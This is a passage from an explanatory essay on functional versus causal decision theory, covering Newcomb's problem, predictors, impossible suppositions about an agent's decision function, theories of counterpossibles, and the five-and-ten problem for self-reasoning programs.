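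This explains how a causal agent may make both of the choices Elga wants. But Elga claimed that anyone who thinks the theory is probably true must endorse the bet on the laws. Someone who holds the past fixed, and who starts out almost certain that she will keep her hand down, will think the theory would probably be false if she raised her hand. She may then bet against the theory even though she firmly believes it.

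## Why is it hard for a functional decision theorist to imagine the dependence absent?

A functional decision theorist can picture an empty box as easily as anyone else. But arguments about that box often run together three different suppositions about an agent and her predictor:

- No tracking: the predictor's guess doesn't depend on the agent's decision function.
- A changed output: the agent's function returns a different answer, and the prediction changes with it.
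- A split output: the predictor computes the agent's function correctly, on the agent's own input, and still gets a different answer from the agent.

A functional agent can't make sense of a split output. She has no trouble supposing that there is no tracking, because that is an ordinary hypothesis about the world. She can also suppose a changed output, even though it is impossible, and she does so whenever she weighs an option she won't take.

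### A predictor who may not be tracking her

Whether a predictor tracks an agent depends on how the predictor makes guesses, and the agent can doubt it like any other fact. The predictor may be a fraud who fills box B on the toss of a coin, or may have studied the wrong person's file. The agent can imagine either case without supposing that arithmetic is different. To represent it, she leaves the arrow from her decision function to the prediction out of her dependence graph.

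She then takes both boxes, for the same reason a causal agent does. She might instead have trusted the predictor, taken one box, found it empty and only then learned that the predictor had tossed a coin. In that case, she would agree that taking both boxes would have got her $1,000.

Usually she won't be certain which kind of predictor she faces. Yudkowsky and Soares don't calculate how sure she must be, but we can do so from the standard prizes. Suppose she assigns probability q to the predictor tracking her with 99% accuracy. If it doesn't track her, box B is full with probability p, whatever she decides.

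- One-boxing is worth q × $990,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000p.
- Two-boxing is worth q × $11,000 + (1 − q) × ($1,000,000p + $1,000).

The terms containing p are the same in both lines, so they cancel. The advantage of one-boxing is then $979,000q − (1 − q) × $1,000, or $980,000q − $1,000. This is positive when q is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%.

An agent who is 99% sure that the predictor is a fraud should therefore still take one box, which gains her $8,800 in expectation. If q is only 0.05%, she should take both, which is worth $510 more in expectation. The threshold is low because box A holds so little. If it held $100,000, q would have to be above about 10%. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* takes much the same approach in Pragmatic FDT, the variant described earlier, which weights each possible match by its probability.

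The value of q must be the same in both lines, because deciding differently wouldn't turn a fraud into a real predictor. If frauds happened to visit mainly people who take both boxes, an evidential agent would count that in favour of taking one, but a functional agent would ignore it. q is a probability about the predictor, not about which decision theory is right. Carl, the causal agent from the previous section, would still take both boxes even if he were certain that the predictor tracks him.

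### A different answer and a different prediction

Suppose the agent is sure that the predictor tracks her. If her function in fact returns one-boxing, then to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that it returns two-boxing, which is impossible, and change the prediction to match within that supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Its proof relies on facts about elliptic curves, and they say that if the theorem were false, we should expect those curves to have different properties. Someone who supposes a mathematical falsehood should also suppose that the facts connected with it change too, and for a functional agent these include the prediction.

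On one reading, though, the supposition is possible. Suppose the winning number in a lottery was 4,417. The winning number could have been even, because another ticket could have won, although 4,417 itself couldn't have been even. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, draws the same distinction for "my decision function". If the phrase means whichever function the agent might have had, its output could have been different, because she could have had another function. The output couldn't have been different if the phrase means the particular function she now has.

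Kocurek favours causal decision theory, but he thinks the second reading is enough to give FDT's recommendations in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. He also thinks this reading suits most people better, since few of us know which function we compute. The impossible version matters for an agent who is certain which function she has and stays certain while supposing that it returned something else. She might have learned it from years of therapy or from brain scans. She might be a decision theorist so convinced of her theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. Or she might be an artificial agent with access to its own source code.

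Others have made similar suggestions. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Such agents are possible, whether or not they follow FDT. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers letting an agent's source code vary with her policy, because the same code can't produce two policies. Chris_Leong would replace the agent's function f with a similar function f′ that returns the other option, in every process that subjunctively depends on the agent's decision. He doesn't yet say how f′ must resemble f.

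These proposals avoid the impossibility, but they don't explain why the prediction should change. If the agent had had f′, a predictor who examined her might have predicted accordingly. But a twin who came to reason like the agent independently would presumably still have had f. Chris_Leong's rule gives the twin f′ as well, which preserves the case for cooperating, but the reason for doing this is still that both of them actually compute f. A functional theorist who avoids impossible suppositions therefore still needs a rule that changes both systems together.

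### One function with two answers

In a split output, the agent takes one box. The predictor, meanwhile, has computed the same function on the same input, without making a mistake, and got two-boxing. Call the function f and the input x:

1. The agent's decision is f(x).
2. The predictor's model computes f correctly on x, so its answer is also f(x).
3. The agent's decision differs from the model's answer.

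The first two lines imply that the decision and the answer are the same, and the third contradicts this. You can see the contradiction without knowing anything about f, whereas you have to work out what f returns to see that a changed output is impossible. Someone who hasn't yet added 6288 and 1048 can suppose that they make 3159 and conclude that two working calculators will both display 3159. The sum is wrong, but she can still reason from it. If she instead supposes that one calculator correctly displays 7336 and the other correctly displays 3159, she can't say what she is supposing the sum to be.

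Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional agent imagines her decision function always returning the same output for the same input, just as she imagines 6288 + 1048 always having the same answer. So she can't imagine today's decision differing from a sufficiently competent prediction made yesterday. A causal theorist will correctly point out that the prediction was made before the choice, but the date can affect what a function returns only if it is part of the input, and a competent predictor would have used the right date.

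People sometimes try to imagine the dependence absent by supposing that they outwit the predictor. But an agent can do that only if her reasoning includes a step that is missing from the predictor's model, which means the model isn't accurate. Suppose an agent is sure she is a one-boxer, and so is almost sure that box B is full. At the last moment she thinks, "The box is full, so I'll take both." That thought is itself a step in her reasoning. If it would change her decision, an accurate model will include it and reach the same conclusion, and the predictor will have left the box empty. The model would also include any second change of mind.

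Several consistent stories come close to a split output:

- There is an error. The predictor's simulation crashes, or the agent's arm slips. Then either the model didn't compute f(x) correctly or the agent's action wasn't f(x).
- The inputs differ. The simulated agent sees a red wall and the real agent sees a blue one, so their answers are f(x) and f(y).
- The functions differ. The predictor used a model from last year, and the agent has since come to make decisions in a different way. The answers are f(x) and g(x).

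A functional agent can imagine all of these, but none of them is a split output, because each lacks something the supposition required, either a correct calculation, the same input or the same function. Randomness doesn't produce a split output either. If the function returns "toss a coin", a correct model of it also returns "toss a coin". The agent's toss and the predictor's may come up differently, but the function has still returned only one output.

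A functional decision theorist finds it hard to imagine the dependence absent while keeping everything that produces it. When she tries to explain how the two calculations could give different results, she finds either a mistake in one of them or a difference between them.

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that nearly all his examples of causal agents doing better than functional ones were logically impossible, at least if the predictors were certain to be right. From one example, the reader derived that a million dollars and nothing are the same amount. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who can be wrong, so his examples were possible. The two were assuming different kinds of predictor. A mismatch between prediction and choice is only unlikely if the predictor is fallible, but it contradicts the description of the case if the predictor is guaranteed to be right.

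### What the empty box could show

Someone who pictures an agent taking only box B and finding it empty may have any of these suppositions in mind, and the picture looks the same in each case.

| What we assume about the predictor | Why box B is empty | What would have happened if the agent had decided to take both |
|---|---|---|
| She tossed a coin | The coin came up that way | Box B would still have been empty, and the agent would have got $1,000 |
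| She tracks the agent but is sometimes wrong | She made a mistake | It depends on the kind of mistake |
| She correctly computed the agent's function on the agent's input | There is no consistent explanation | There is no clear answer |

In the middle row, the dependence is reversed rather than absent. Yudkowsky and Soares's model of Newcomb's problem has a variable for whether the predictor is accurate this time. When she is inaccurate, she predicts the opposite of what the agent will do. Consider an agent who took only box B and found it empty. If the agent had decided to take both boxes, and the predictor had still been inaccurate, she would have predicted that the agent would take one, and the agent would have gone home with $1,001,000.

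The predictor's mistakes could also arise in another way. Suppose she copies the function's answer in 98% of games and tosses a fair coin in the other 2%. She is still right 99% of the time. But now an agent who takes one box and finds it empty knows that the predictor tossed a coin. The prediction in that game did not track the function's answer, so box B would have been empty whatever the agent chose.

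In both versions, box B is 98 percentage points more likely to be full if the agent's function returns one-boxing than if it returns two-boxing, which gives the $980,000 in the earlier calculation. She can therefore choose without knowing which version is true. Which version is true matters only if she looks back at an unlucky game and wonders what she missed.

Schwarz thinks the normal rules of English favour Carl's answer. If you were to take only box B, you would get an empty box, because the predictor could be wrong and has been wrong before. He allows that when the predictor is very reliable, there is also a backtracking reading on which you would get a million.

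His argument relies on the possibility of a mistake, so it doesn't require anyone to imagine a split output. A functional theorist can accept what he says about English. He also advises Yudkowsky and Soares to talk only about what would happen if FDT returned a different output, rather than what would happen if the agent acted differently. This seems like good advice. An agent can agree that the box would have been empty if she had taken only that box, and still choose by asking what it would have contained if her function had returned one-boxing.

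When we suppose that the predictor made no mistake, the scenario contains a contradiction, but we don't see it because we picture neither the agent's reasoning nor the predictor's. We would see it if we wrote out both calculations side by side. They would start from the same input and follow the same rules but reach different results, so one of them would contain a mistake at the first line where they differed.

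Chris_Leong suggests that people are comfortable leaving the reasoning out because doing so is easier and usually gives the same result. Suppose someone defects in a prisoner's dilemma, and we imagine her cooperating. In the causal theorist's version, she is the kind of person who defects right up to the moment of choice, and then she "magically" cooperates. A fuller story would also change her past so that she was always going to cooperate, but it would take a lot of work to construct. If you are wondering what would have happened if you had taken an umbrella, it rarely matters why you would have taken it. In Newcomb's problem it does matter, because the predictor has studied how you make decisions.

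He calls the causal theorist's version inconsistent. That charge is too strong if we allow a small departure from the laws of nature just before the choice, as Lewis did. But his explanation still shows how a habit that works well in nearly all situations could mislead us about predictors.

### Does a causal agent imagine a contradiction?

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse causal theorists of asking us to imagine an agent acting differently while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz questions this accusation, suggesting that when we consider what would happen if an agent took one box, we also imagine her decision function returning one-boxing.

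This amounts to a split output only if we also assume that the predictor correctly computed the function we are now imagining. A causal theorist needn't assume that. Carl can imagine that his function differs slightly from the one the predictor modelled, so that she was wrong about him. His scene is then one of the consistent stories listed above.

Some causal theories explicitly rule out contradictions. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment judges an option by what happens in possible worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. This holds the contents of box B fixed but lets the prediction turn out right or wrong, since that depends partly on what she does. Because the worlds must be possible, following this rule never requires imagining one function returning two answers on the same input.

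So causal agents needn't contradict themselves, and the functional theorist must have a different complaint. Carl works out what he would get if he weren't quite the agent the predictor studied. But if her model of him is accurate, he will be that agent whatever he decides. A functional theorist thinks he should compare only outcomes consistent with this, while a causal theorist thinks he should hold the contents of the box fixed because he can't affect them.

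### Accepting one impossibility and refusing another

A functional agent supposes that her function returns something it doesn't return, although this is impossible. Yet she refuses to suppose that it returns two different answers, because this is impossible. Functional theorists need to explain why impossibility rules out the second supposition but not the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal and functional hypotheticals both contain impossibilities, and that the only difference is a practical one, since functional agents get rich while causal agents complain that predictors punish rationality. This doesn't explain why a functional agent may use some impossibilities and not others.

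In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent suspects that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, and feels that a causal agent ought to notice that she can't escape Death. Soares answers that any deterministic algorithm has to imagine some impossibilities to choose, and that the question is which ones it should imagine.

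Soares describes the correspondent as feeling that escape is in some sense "too impossible to consider". He regards this feeling as an argument for FDT in disguise, because acting on it means respecting a logical link that isn't causal.

The most promising explanation for why one impossibility is worse than another is that changing a variable's value is different from cutting its connections. Suppose you are deciding whether to flip a switch. You imagine the switch on, follow the wire to the lamp and conclude that the lamp would light up. You don't imagine cutting the wire at the same time, because then you would learn nothing about what flipping the switch does. You may suspect that the wire is already cut, but that is a separate hypothesis with its own probability, like the suspicion that the predictor is a fraud.

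When a functional agent supposes a changed output, she gives her decision function a new value and follows the arrows to both her action and the prediction. A variable has only one value at a time, so to represent a split output, with one value reaching her action and another reaching the prediction, she would have to cut one of the arrows or replace the function with two variables. Pearl's interventions never cut the arrows that lead out of the variable being set, and causal agents follow the same rule, so a functional agent who refuses to imagine a split output isn't making a special exception for predictors.

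There is also a reason to treat the two impossibilities differently that doesn't rely on graphs. When the agent starts to deliberate, she doesn't know whether her function returns one-boxing or two-boxing, and her deliberation settles which. The supposition that the output is split is false whatever she decides, so she gains nothing by including it among her options.

Soares makes a related point when he claims that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. A programmer writes an algorithm that models the outcome of each action and returns the best one, so that it would be contradictory for the algorithm, run correctly, to return anything worse. In the same way, an agent who settles on one-boxing makes it impossible for her function to return two-boxing in that situation. She can't make a split output impossible by choosing, because it was already impossible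 before she began.

These arguments rebut the charge that functional theorists choose their impossibilities arbitrarily. They are less successful at showing that supposing a different output is harmless. The definition of an agent's function, together with her beliefs, goals and observations, determines the function's output. If she supposes a different output and leaves all of these unchanged, she does cut connections, though they are the ones leading into the output. Pearl's method allows this, since intervening on a variable removes the arrows that lead into it.

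But she then has to know which facts the output depends on and which facts depend on it. With a switch and a lamp, she can tell from physics. In arithmetic, the direction of dependence is much less clear. She can add 6288 and 1048 to get 7336, but she can also subtract 1048 from 7336 to get 6288. If she supposes that the sum is 3159, she can't tell from the arithmetic which of the other numbers to keep.

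A causal theorist can also reject the graph. He may use one variable for what goes on in the agent's head and another for what went on in the predictor's. He can then change the choice and leave the prediction alone without cutting any arrow that leads out of the choice. The functional theorist will object that both variables stand for the same function and so must have the same value. The causal theorist can agree that they will match but deny that this is relevant to what he should do. The difference between values and connections therefore shows that functional agents can refuse a split output without being inconsistent, but it doesn't show that causal agents choose badly.

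A functional agent also isn't bound by every link stated in a problem's description. In one version of the cosmic ray problem in MIRI's exchange, the agent is supposed to know that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her brain. A causal or functional agent takes the $100 anyway, which shows that the description was false of her. Soares counts this as a strength because it lets her avoid a bad outcome that someone has tried to stipulate. But the functional agent does accept a stipulated link between her decision and a prediction, because the predictor computes her decision function and the ray doesn't.

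She therefore needs to be able to tell a predictor from a ray. If she isn't sure which she faces, she can assign a probability to each, as she did with the suspected fraud. But this helps only if there is a fact about whether the predictor computes her function, and MacAskill used the foreign calculator to argue that there may not be one.

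## Can one reason coherently about a function giving an output that it does not give?

Even if there is a fact about which systems compute an agent's decision function, she must still suppose that the function returns something it doesn't in order to compare her options. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, complained that it says too little about how this kind of supposition works. As far as he knew, nobody had a good model of supposing the impossible.

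### If everything follows, the agent can't compare anything

Mathematicians often suppose something impossible to refute it. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. None of those primes divides the result, so there must be another prime, which contradicts the supposition. In such proofs, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition, even a contradiction. Schwarz argues that if an agent's suppositions work the same way, FDT is "doomed", because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.

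If 6288 + 1048 were 3159, then 7336 would equal 3159, because the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 3159 from both sides gives 4177 = 0, and dividing by 4177 gives 1 = 0. Multiplying by a million then shows that a box holding $1,000,000 holds $0. A false supposition about a decision function also leads to a contradiction. If we write 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and the function returns 1, then supposing that it returns 2 gives 1 = 2. So if the function had returned two-boxing, box B would have been empty and would also have held $1,000,000, and Schwarz adds that it would have held a round square.

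An agent who put all these conditionals into the expected utility formula would prefer whichever option she is certain her function does not return. Suppose she is certain that it returns one-boxing, which is worth $990,000. Everything is true on the supposition that it returns two-boxing, so she gives probability 1 both to winning $1,001,000 and to winning $1,000. Even if she counts only these two outcomes, she values two-boxing at $1,002,000 and prefers it. If she is instead certain that her function returns two-boxing, which is worth $11,000, the same mistake makes her value one-boxing at $1,000,000.

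The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* tentatively suggests using explosion to identify what FDT recommends. If you can prove that 0 = 1 from the supposition that FDT recommends some act, then FDT doesn't recommend it. Discarding every such supposition leaves only the true one. But then the agent has no alternatives to compare. If her function returns one-boxing, she discards two-boxing as contradictory, and vice versa, so whatever she was already going to do passes the test.

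### Open conjectures and settled ones

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the difficulty is only technical, since mathematicians reason about possibly contradictory claims every day. Number theorists, for example, reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an agent only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's guess would change if her own algorithm had a different output, and doesn't need to be able to suppose every impossibility. People seem to manage this fairly well, since they can often tell when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on what that person expects.

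The comparison with number theorists is weaker than it looks, because it holds only while an agent is unsure what her function returns. A number theorist who supposes that the twin prime conjecture is false doesn't know whether it is true. She gives each answer some probability, so she can use ordinary conditional probability to work out what else she would expect if she learned that it was false. Once somebody proves the conjecture, she gives its falsehood probability zero and can no longer condition on it in the ordinary way.

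Even then, she may be answering the wrong question. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* describes a detective who has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith. The detective then finds that Smith was abroad, so Jones must be guilty. Asked why she brought both of them in, she says, "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith." This is true as a remark about her evidence but false as a remark about the crime, because Smith would still have been abroad.

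The philosopher Barbara Vetter holds that counterpossibles are trivial unless we read them as remarks about evidence. If she is right, the number theorists' example doesn't help FDT much. An agent who asks what her evidence suggests, given that her function returns two-boxing, reasons much as an evidential agent does. A functional agent instead asks what depends on her function's output.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example that suits the functional theorist better. Computer scientists don't know whether P = NP, which means, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it could, much of the encryption on the internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein think this conditional would still seem correct after someone proved that P ≠ NP. That is plausible,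 because the conditional seems to describe what encryption relies on, and a proof wouldn't change that.

However, they drew a more cautious conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares did two years later. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something other than what it returns, and what would happen to other logical statements. They say it is "not clear that these questions are meaningful", and doubt that a satisfactory general method exists. People do cope with everyday predictors, but this shows only that we have useful rules of thumb, not that there is a correct answer for them to approximate.

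### How much else would change?

To avoid explosion, an agent must let some consequences follow from her supposition and block others. She wants to conclude that the predictor would have foreseen her choice, but not that 1 = 0. Even a sum shows how many ways there are to draw the line. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336:

- The rest of arithmetic stays the same. Subtracting 1048 from both sides then shows that 6288 is not equal to 6288, and it soon follows that no number equals itself.
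- Addition has a single exception. (1 + 6288) + 1047 is still 7336, but 6288 + (1 + 1047) isn't, so the way you group the numbers now matters.
- The plus sign stands for some other operation, such as subtraction.
- "1048" is the name of some other number.
- People write whatever comes after an equals sign in base 16, where "7336" means 29,494.

Only the first two cases change any arithmetic. In the others, people just write it differently. The same choice arises for a decision function. If we suppose that it returns two-boxing, we could mean that it has one odd exception, that it weighs options differently in general, that the words "decision function" refer to something else, or that logic itself is different. Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to choose among these to define the "true" operator, as they would have liked to do.

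Schwarz asks a similar question about other decisions. Suppose FDT recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. When an agent supposes that FDT recommended a different act in P, can she assume that its recommendation in P′ stays the same? If she can't, she may choose an act in P because of the benefits of a different act in P′. For example, she might take one box because she thinks a function that recommended this would also recommend turning down a bad loan next week.

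The natural answer is to change the function's output for this input and no other. The formula for FDT seems to work this way, because it intervenes on the function's output for one set of beliefs and observations. But Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes want the change to spread to other inputs. They describe an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000, which will take a few dozen trips to the gym, and values skipping a trip at $1,000. A causal agent always skips, because going today won't make him go next week, but a functional agent goes, because she sees that next week's decision will be like this one and assumes she will decide it the same way.

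Yet her input next week won't be exactly the same, because the date will be different and she will remember whether she went this week. The argument works only if changing this week's output also changes the output for all inputs that are similar in the relevant respects, and the formula doesn't define which respects are relevant.

A reader of Schwarz's post describes a case where the spread would do harm. Three identical autopilots steer a plane, and a circuit follows the majority so that a cosmic ray hitting one of them does no damage. An autopilot that follows causal decision theory has trouble choosing a command, because if the other two agree, they will outvote it whatever it does. One that follows FDT supposes that all three commands change together. But the autopilots issue commands many times a second, in nearly identical circumstances. If a different command now implied different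 commands a moment ago, the plane would not be where its instruments show it to be, and the reader concludes that the plane would crash.

Schwarz didn't see why it would, since a supposition can conflict with what one knows. A defender of FDT could also reply that the input includes the instrument readings, which differ each time. Supposing a different command for the current readings would then not change the earlier commands. This is a good answer for the plane, but it treats slightly different inputs as separate, while the gym argument treats them as linked.

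Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single action, although they leave it out of most of their paper. This version could ease the conflict, because the agent can compare a policy of going to the gym each week with a policy of never going, without guessing how one week's output affects another's. But a policy covers only her own possible observations, so it remains unclear what to suppose about someone with different goals, or about a function that merely resembles hers.

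### Supposing a different function instead

In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares call FDT′, the agent tries to avoid the impossibility by supposing that she had a different function. They reject it because the predictor studied her real function, which would still have to return an output that it doesn't.

The argument works if she imagines switching functions after the prediction. But she could instead imagine that she had the other function all along, so that the predictor studied that one. Then no function has to return an output it doesn't actually return. FDT′ can therefore handle a predictor who examines the agent, but it can't handle the independent twin discussed earlier, because the twin would keep the original function.

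She also has to decide which other function to imagine. Many functions take one box in Newcomb's problem but differ in almost everything else. If she imagines having used one of them all her life, she may have to imagine a different career, different friends and a different bank balance. All of this is possible, but how far should the change spread? Chris_Leong's replacement function, f′, raises the same question.

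Chris_Leong also suggests that the agent could set aside what she knows about herself, piece by piece, until more than one decision is consistent with the rest, and then compare the possible agents who fit that description. It is hard to know how much to set aside. Suppose that after taking one box she will choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both she will choose between nothing and $10 million. If she sets aside everything about how she decides, then some of the one-boxers she considers take the $1,000 and others the $2,000, so one-boxing has no definite value.

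If she remembers that she prefers more money to less, each option has a definite value. With a predictor who is always right, two-boxing is worth $10,001,000 and one-boxing $1,002,000. But the same knowledge may already determine her choice, leaving her with only one consistent option again. Chris_Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all three choices.

On one of the two readings of "my decision function" described earlier, the phrase picks out whichever function the agent might have had, so supposing a different output needn't be impossible. Kocurek identifies a condition under which the two readings no longer come apart, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function the agent really has. She meets the condition if she is certain that δ would still be her function in both of these cases:

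1. She supposes that her function, whichever it may be, returned some option a.
2. She supposes that δ itself returned a.

Given a few modest assumptions, an agent like this has to suppose something impossible, because whenever she imagines choosing differently, she imagines δ returning something else. Most people aren't like this. If you usually take one box and imagine taking both, you probably imagine having been a little greedier, rather than exactly the same way of thinking, applied to the same considerations, leading to a different answer.

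Kocurek thinks the condition may suit some artificial agents better, but knowing one's own source code isn't enough to meet it. A program that has read its own code can still suppose that its programmer had written something else, just as someone who knows her height can suppose that she was taller. To meet the condition, the program must also keep its code fixed while supposing that its output was different.

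Keeping the code fixed may seem perverse, because the agent could instead imagine a possible world in which she had different code. It breaks the rule that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one, which the philosopher Daniel Nolan discussed in 1997 under the name Strangeness of Impossibility. But Kocurek's survey includes a case that also seems to break this rule. A student writes a program that looks for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The case concerns the claim that if this program printed "Contradiction!", the axioms would be consistent.

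The claim seems false, although a faulty computer could print the word even if the axioms were consistent. We judge the claim by assuming that the computer works and letting the mathematics change. A functional agent does something similar when she assumes that she and the predictor both work properly and lets her function's output change. The example shows that this way of thinking isn't peculiar to FDT, though it doesn't show that she should use it to choose.

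### Impossible worlds and mathematical variables

The most common way to make sense of counterpossibles is to extend Stalnaker's account, which looks to the nearest possible world where the "if" part is true. As Kocurek explains, the extension just allows that world to be impossible. David Lewis rejected impossible worlds because he thought other worlds were as real as ours. Most metaphysicians now think of a world as something more like a complete description, which can be inconsistent without anything impossible existing. It can include "6288 + 1048 is 3159" without including everything that follows from it, so explosion isn't a problem.

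The problem is deciding which impossible world is nearest. Suppose the agent's function returns one-boxing and box B is full. In one impossible world, her function returns two-boxing and the predictor has left the box empty. In another, her function returns two-boxing and the box is still full. The first preserves the link between her function and the prediction, while the second preserves more of the facts about what is in the room. FDT's answer depends on the first being nearer, but the theory of impossible worlds doesn't require this. Nolan and others think that context helps determine which worlds count as near. That may be enough for understanding a conversation, but in a dispute about Newcomb's problem each side can propose a context that favours its answer.

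Other philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson, extend causal models with variables for facts that could not have been otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares's dependence graph is a model of this kind. The arithmetic that led from 6288 + 1048 = 3159 to an empty box worth a million needed both 3159 and 7336 as values of the same sum. An intervention replaces 7336 with 3159, and the agent then follows the arrows, so she never has both values to combine.

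But this works only because the graph leaves out most of mathematics. Suppose she adds a variable for whether the sum is even. She may want it to change along with the sum, since 3159 is odd. If she also adds the rule for adding two numbers, she must decide whether that changes too and, if it does, what happens to other sums. The graph prevents explosion, but when she draws it, she has to decide how far the change should spread.

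### Shifts of interpretation and the laws of probability

Schwarz also worries that supposing a different output violates the laws of probability. When an agent supposes that her function returned something other than its actual output, she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she couldn't rely on anything if she became unsure whether 0 = 1. But the axioms imply that her supposition is false, so while supposing it she is certain of both the axioms and something they rule out.

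This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that a representation theorem by James Joyce applies to FDT as well as to causal decision theory. The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions, she ranks her options as if she were maximising expected utility. Schwarz points out that it assumes her probabilities still obey the usual laws after she makes a supposition.

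Part of this problem isn't special to FDT. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic but hasn't worked out a long sum is also certain of the axioms and unsure of something they imply. The usual laws of probability describe an ideal reasoner who knows every logical consequence of what she believes. So the worry undermines the claim that Joyce's theorem applies to a functional agent without further work, but it doesn't show that she is more confused than anyone else who is unsure of a mathematical result.

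Kocurek proposes a repair. In an extreme case, an agent supposes that some claim A is both true and not true. On that supposition, A and "not A" each have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. He argues that the conflict comes from confusing the agent's use of "not" with our own. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that "A or not A" is always true, but we can still describe their beliefs using ordinary logic.

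Let ¬A stand for the agent's "not A", and −A for ours, which is true exactly when A isn't. When she supposes that A and ¬A are both true, her "not" no longer means what ours does, so A and ¬A each have probability 1 while −A has probability 0. The laws of probability apply to −A, and the probabilities of A and −A still add up to 1.

Kocurek thinks that when we suppose something impossible, we are often changing what words mean. His survey gives the example of astronomers redefining "planet" in 2006 to exclude Pluto, because many other bodies had similar physical properties. They could truthfully have said that if Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be too. This is true if we imagine using the word differently, but false if we keep the present definition and imagine a larger Pluto, because the other objects would not have changed.

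On this approach, an agent who supposes that her decision function returned two-boxing looks for a new interpretation of those words and a world where they are true under it. She then checks what else is true there. Kocurek admits that only some of the vast number of possible interpretations are reasonable, so he doesn't regard this as a complete theory.

It isn't clear that this repair, which lets the function's name stand for a different function, gives FDT what it needs. Using the name differently doesn't empty box B, just as using "planet" differently doesn't move anything in the solar system. To imagine the box empty, the agent must also imagine that the predictor's model computes whatever function the name now stands for. She could equally imagine that it still computes the old function. Her probabilities can obey the laws of probability in either case, so the repair can't help her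 choose between them.

### Are all counterpossibles trivially true?

Some philosophers think that none of these theories is needed, because every counterpossible is true. Lewis imagined someone responding to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" Kocurek calls this view vacuism and names Timothy Williamson as one of its recent defenders.

Vacuists have to explain why some counterpossibles seem false. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, that is, constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. This is impossible, but it still seems false that if he had done it, he would have ended world hunger. Williamson thinks we rely on a rule of thumb that two conditionals with the same "if" part can't both be true when their conclusions conflict. We easily accept that if Hobbes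 had squared the circle, he would not have ended world hunger, so we reject the claim that he would have. The rule works well for possible suppositions, but on his view it misleads us about impossible ones.

Williamson compares this to the sentence "Every golden mountain is a valley", which sounds false but is true in classical logic because there are no golden mountains. Critics reply that people don't always follow the rule of thumb. For example, "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" don't sound incompatible. Williamson allows that we sometimes know better than our rules of thumb. Kocurek notes that this makes it hard to see what could count as evidence against Williamson's explanation.

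Other vacuists, Nina Emery and Christopher Hill, suggest that we use trivially true counterpossibles to convey something else. If a friend is worried about losing a race, you might tell her, "If you lose, you lose," meaning that losing wouldn't be so bad. Kocurek objects that this kind of implied meaning normally disappears when you say you doubt the sentence. It would be odd to say, "I doubt that if you lose, you lose," but it is natural to doubt that Hobbes would have ended world hunger if he had squared the circle.

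*Against Vacuism* argues that scientists use counterpossibles that can be true or false, and that mathematicians can do the same. Whenever we suppose something false, we give up some background assumptions to make room for it. If you imagine that it had rained yesterday, you stop assuming that the streets were dry. On this account, vacuists reach their conclusion because they don't make similar room for impossible suppositions. *The counterpossibles of science* replies that even a trivially true counterpossible can tell us something useful about the world if it appears in the right kind of argument. So the usefulness of counterpossibles to scientists doesn't settle whether they are all trivially true.

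If vacuism is correct, a functional agent can't rank her options by asking which counterpossibles are true, since all of them are. Kocurek also describes the opposite view, that most or all counterpossibles are false, although he knows of nobody who has defended it in print. This view wouldn't help FDT either, because every outcome of an option the agent won't take would have probability zero. The option would then be worth nothing, and whatever she was going to do would look best.

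But a functional theorist needn't yield to the vacuist, because an agent uses hypotheticals to choose, not to make claims about what English sentences mean. She can set a variable in her graph to "two-boxing" and follow the arrows without asserting any conditional. A vacuist can accept that she does this, and even that it makes her rich. The functional theorist still needs a reason to use one graph rather than another, because a causal theorist can also set variables and follow arrows.

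Kocurek doubts that a single graph or ordering of worlds will suit every case. He suggests that artificial agents could use machine learning to find out which graphs or orderings bring them the most utility across a range of typical situations. This might produce agents that do well against predictors, but it wouldn't settle the argument with causal theorists, who already accept that one-boxers tend to get more money and deny that this makes their choice rational. Kocurek would find an account of how agents should judge the probability of a counterpossible more satisfying.

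## What goes wrong when a program reasons about its own output?

Impossible suppositions also cause trouble in programs short enough to check line by line. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that values only money must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10, but a program that chooses by proving what each option leads to can take the $5 instead. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing this danger.

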